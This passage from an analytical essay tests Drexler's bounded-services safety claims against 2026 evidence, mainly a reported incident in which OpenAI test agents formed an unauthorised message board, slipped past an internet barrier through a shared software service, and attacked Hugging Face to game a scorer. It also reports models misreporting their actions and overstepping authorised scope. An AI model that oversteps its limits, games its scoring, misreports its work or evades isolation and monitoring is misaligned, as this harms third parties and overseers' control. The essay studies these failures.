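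Later comparisons mostly support Tran and Kiela's findings on reasoning tasks. *PACE* (2026) lists several that matched budgets, including one with 23 models and 5,500 runs, in which debate among agents often did no better than a majority vote over several answers from a model.

Teams can also catch mistakes, however. Kim and colleagues measured about 23 per cent fewer factual errors than with a single agent when an orchestrator checked the subagents' work or the agents challenged one another. This supports the case for critics in Drexler's section 12.8, even when the critics are copies of the system they criticise.

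### What the builders recommend

Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, argued against using teams of agents in June 2025, the same month that Anthropic described its own. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that reliability depends mainly on what an agent knows when it acts. In his example, one subagent makes the background for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird and another makes the bird. Each makes reasonable choices about style, but the parts don't fit together. According to a summary on *Cognition / Devin*, a page about the company's principles, Yan wanted agents to share their full records rather than single messages. An interview published as jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares communication between agents to a game of telephone.

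Cognition took this position while selling a single agent, Devin, and gave no measurements to support it. But Cognition and Anthropic disagreed less than their headlines suggest. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that Anthropic's design is less effective for tightly interdependent work such as coding, which is what Devin does.

Yan partly revised his view ten months later in *Multi-Agents*. As gu-log's *context-engineering* summarises it, only one agent should make changes, while others contribute "intelligence, not actions". In one of Cognition's working designs, a reviewer starts without the history of the agent that wrote the code. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58 per cent of them severe. Lacking that history would handicap an agent that had to continue the work, but it may help a reviewer avoid reading the code with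 the writer's assumptions in mind.

In December 2024, Anthropic advised developers in its guide *Building Effective Agents* to start with the simplest design that works. It recommended fixed workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where developers can't predict the number of steps. Its reasons were cost, speed and predictability, and it did not mention superintelligence. Drexler had hoped that good engineering would match his advice in this way, although Anthropic also told developers when to build an agent.

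### Who repeated the advice

Drexler restated the recommendation in 2023 as the "open agency model". He compares an AI system to an organisation in which different people draw up plans, criticise them, choose among them and carry them out. In an open agency, several AI systems propose plans, others assess the costs and risks, people make the important choices, and further systems do bounded pieces of the work. CAIS described a pool of services but said little about which services would call on which others. The open agency model gives each system a role, and it suits general models better, since the same model can take on different roles.

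In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. They also suggest using such a system to estimate the danger of an agent's proposed actions and block those that are too risky. Drexler's advice is much less restrictive, since his services include agents that drive cars.

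Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as they give up more control to a system. Their scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to an agent that writes and runs its own code without human limits. They oppose building the last kind but accept less autonomous agents that people still control.

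None of these proposals supplies the missing trial. Bengio and colleagues describe a design. Mitchell and colleagues argue from the harm that agents could do, and that argument could hold even if the safer system were somewhat slower or weaker. Drexler makes the more ambitious claim that developers give up nothing.

### Where "need not build" holds

The comparisons don't weaken Drexler's claim if the alternative to services is an AGI agent in his sense. Models with fixed weights did all the work, each job had a definite end, and no task required a system that rewrites itself. But nobody had an AGI agent to test, so the trials can't show that one would have had no advantage.

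The claim that developers need not build a unified agent holds for some kinds of work and fails for others. They don't need one for jobs with predictable steps, such as translating contracts or processing invoices, because a workflow is easier to test and usually cheaper to run. They also don't need one for research that divides into independent parts, where a team of agents can do better than a single agent if the buyer will pay for the tokens. A separate system is also well suited to checking finished work.

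The claim fails for long jobs in which every step depends on the ones before. In planning, the best team's success rate was about two-fifths lower than the single agent's. The gap was smaller in programming, where the best teams roughly tied with the single agent, but Cognition still found it best to let one agent make all the changes. The debugging tasks that METR uses to measure long horizons also have steps that depend on earlier ones, so the claim is weakest in a field where agents have improved quickly and companies pay a lot for them.

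Even there, the agent's job can stay bounded. A developer can give a single agent one bug to fix, a budget and a stopping point, and Drexler would still call it a service. But the developer gives up the structure from section 12.7. For this kind of work, the advice to bound the task looks feasible with little sacrifice, but the advice to divide the system does not.

None of these experiments measured how much of people's time each design takes, though Drexler counts human effort as part of a service's cost. In the earlier example, the buyer preferred the agent because an employee had to move work between services ten times. An orchestrator does this itself, so the buyer would no longer have the main reason to prefer a unified agent for work that divides well.

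Services could also score better in future tests. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for every model and did not tune them for teamwork, and Epoch AI expects developers to train future agents to work together. A trial of components trained for their separate roles would be much closer to what Drexler proposed than any test of copies of a model.

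## Did bounded tasks keep AI agents within bounds?

Drexler recommends bounded services both for their performance and because he thinks they are safer than AGI agents. His safety argument depends largely on a claim about optimisation. For any bounded task, he calls it "exactly wrong" to assume, as writers on AI risk often had, that the harder developers optimise a system, the more it can do and the more dangerous it gets (11.6).

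### The claim about optimisation

Part of the claim is about ability. Optimisation removes skills that a task doesn't need if the developer counts the resources they use. In section 9.3 Drexler writes that competencies far from a system's task, such as proving theorems for a vision system, will be "reliably absent". Developers can even penalise a system's use of computing by more than its actual cost, purely to shape the system (8.5). Working out a surprising way to reach a goal takes a lot of planning, so a system with no spare capacity would seldom do it.

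Effects beyond the limits of a bounded objective do not raise the system's score, so optimisation does not favour them. If the objective also penalises side effects, stronger optimisation reduces the harm. Drexler calls these "natural conditions for AI services" (8.1), with reckless development as the main exception.

Section 9.4 leaves a gap in this argument. Drexler writes that a system trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, but that those tasks will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". A costly activity that helps with the job could therefore survive any amount of optimisation. A system with a bounded goal could still pursue it by harmful means, like a clerk who burgles an office to finish a filing on time.

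### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out other ways of getting the flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Each exercise had a client, a definite result and an end, so by Drexler's definition the agents were providing a service.

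Some agents did not stay within bounds. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises and read the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents made contact through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

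OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were probably no more than 3.5 per cent of them. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, over 90 per cent soon took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

To find the motive, the investigators had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 attacking agents that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven were labeled as interested in the program that would score their work, 89 in finding a solution or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely. They concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made answers. On either account, the agents attacked another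 company in order to pass a test. The listed motives do not include long-term survival or power for its own sake.

### Why a narrow task led so far outside

Most of the agents could already obtain the flag by working out how ExploitGym generated it. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. In many exercises that weakness could not be exploited, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might have clues. But OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

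Impossible exercises caused much of the problem. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other exercise.

The table uses invented figures to show why this matters. An agent earns 1 point for passing and loses points for the computing it uses. On the solvable exercise, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing if it stays inside its limits and a 92 per cent chance if it goes outside them. On the impossible exercise, it has no chance inside its limits and a 15 per cent chance outside them.

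| What the agent does | Solvable exercise | Impossible exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Works inside its limits | 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 | 0 − 0.02 = −0.02 |
| Goes outside them | 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Goes outside and pays a 0.10 penalty | 0.72 | −0.05 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 |

The cost of computing keeps the agent inside its limits on the solvable exercise, as Drexler would expect. On the impossible one, going outside them is the best choice unless the objective penalises it, in which case stopping is best. The penalty also has to grow with the agent's ability, because a better model with a 40 per cent chance of success outside its limits would still gain 0.20 after the same penalty. So harder optimisation narrows behaviour if the penalty for overstepping is large enough, but otherwise finds more ways to overstep.

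A trained network need not make any such calculation. But training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, and OpenAI found that its training had rewarded overstepping. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page it was using had no way to set the time. The agent took control of more of the computer than OpenAI had intended, changed the time, and was rewarded. Such probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

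The agents also had a lot of time. OpenAI gave some of them far more computing power for reasoning than its products allow, and agents that used more of it were more likely to end up on the board.

Some of what happened there doesn't fit the arithmetic, because agents gave up their own chances in order to help others. Several ended their runs early to send back information about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." OpenAI thinks the agents learned to cooperate in training, where they shared a task and had an approved way to communicate. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

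An agent that ends its own run to help its peers is hardly pursuing self-preservation, one of the classic instrumental goals. The agents did pursue another, resource acquisition, by collecting access and credentials that might be useful later. Drexler had argued that such behaviour comes from goals of indefinite scope, but here it came from hundreds of agents that had small goals, worked together and passed on their unfinished projects.

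By passing on projects, agents also weakened the limit on time, and with it the separation Drexler wanted between doing one task and learning over many. The agent that started the board handed its notes to another agent with the same exercise and a much larger budget, so the work continued after the first agent's run ended. OpenAI had unknowingly erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it rebuilt the service that hosted it. Agents set up a new one two days later, and the model that drove this had trained while the earlier board existed.

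### A model meant for customers

The main model in the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. By contrast, OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming product Codex in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

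According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved on "laziness", or stopping short when a task gets hard. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. The table shows the same problem. A customer wants an agent that keeps going when the obvious method fails, but sometimes the only methods left are ones the customer has not allowed.

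Britain's AI Security Institute had already found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulated tests, the model carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it continued after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation. The result still counts against the idea that optimising for bounded tasks reliably narrows behaviour, because the more capable model overstepped more than four times as often.

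The July attack was not the only real one. By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

### The defence that nobody tried the design

Drexler's defenders can fairly reply that the system that failed in July did not follow his design. OpenAI used general models trained to persist through long tasks and to cooperate, rather than separately tested components. The scorer did not penalise overstepping, and training had sometimes rewarded it. This was not careful development by the standard of section 8.4, so the attack is weaker evidence against the safety claim than it would be if OpenAI had penalised side effects from the start.

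The agents were also nearly all alike, since about 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of the prototype. Drexler argues that such similarity makes collusion easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggest this was because sender and reader were the same or similar models. A varied group of specialists might have found it harder to cooperate.

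But Drexler made his claim about optimisation for "any bounded task", not just for specialist systems, and wrote that his points about limits scale to "systems of any level of intelligence and competence" (9.4). He counts task-focused agents as services, and says that open-ended learning and general competence do not imply problematic goals or necessarily lead to instrumental ones (7.6). These statements cover a general model with a bounded task, although he warns that keeping to the services model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors" (7.7).

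Specialisation would not have removed the most dangerous skill, because ExploitGym's exercises required breaking into software. A narrow system optimised for those exercises could also have broken out of its test environment. It might not have been able to recruit and organise hundreds of other agents, and without them the attack would have been much smaller.

The exception for reckless development is harder to assess. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's own report says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. California's attorney general sued the company in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and disclosed only 27 of those cases, according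 to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that all large developers face such risks, according to Inc. Russia.

A court may well find that OpenAI was careless, but most of what went wrong was ordinary. The exercises contained faults, the budgets were generous and scoring depended only on the answer. Drexler thought developers could be expected to notice and avoid arrangements that produce unexpected behaviour (11.7). But in late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and the company was still running similar evaluations in July. If a leading laboratory does this while testing for safety, the conditions Drexler called natural take deliberate work.

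On this evidence, a bounded task is not enough to produce bounded behaviour. The July attack and the simulated tests are both counterexamples, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the problem also affects models that a company has prepared for customers. The evidence also weakens the broader claim that systems built as Drexler advised avoid the classic risks, but that claim remains open because it depends on more than the task.

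### Limits outside the task

The controls in section 12.7 do not depend on what a system is trying to do. They include limits on information, resources and how parts combine. Such limits would matter most when the task itself gives an agent a reason to overstep.

OpenAI had applied some of these limits in July, and they failed. It had cut the agents off from the internet but let them all use one internal service for installing software, and they used that service to communicate with each other and get past the barrier. This was a real failure of an information limit, although a single barrier with a service shared by all the agents is a poor version of what Drexler described. Limits on resources were loose for the agents with the largest budgets. Only the barrier stopped separate agents from combining into a group, and no monitor was reading their reasoning.

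The closest thing to a test of tighter limits came after the attack. OpenAI found that running a model with the commercial product's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which it compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its monitoring of agents' reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In both cases, OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards in hindsight. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and in July one agent that found a way in was enough to bring in hundreds.

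Nobody has yet compared general agents with separately tested components on the same bounded exercises, under the same limits. Outside researchers may soon be better placed to try, because OpenAI has started a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo, however, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance.
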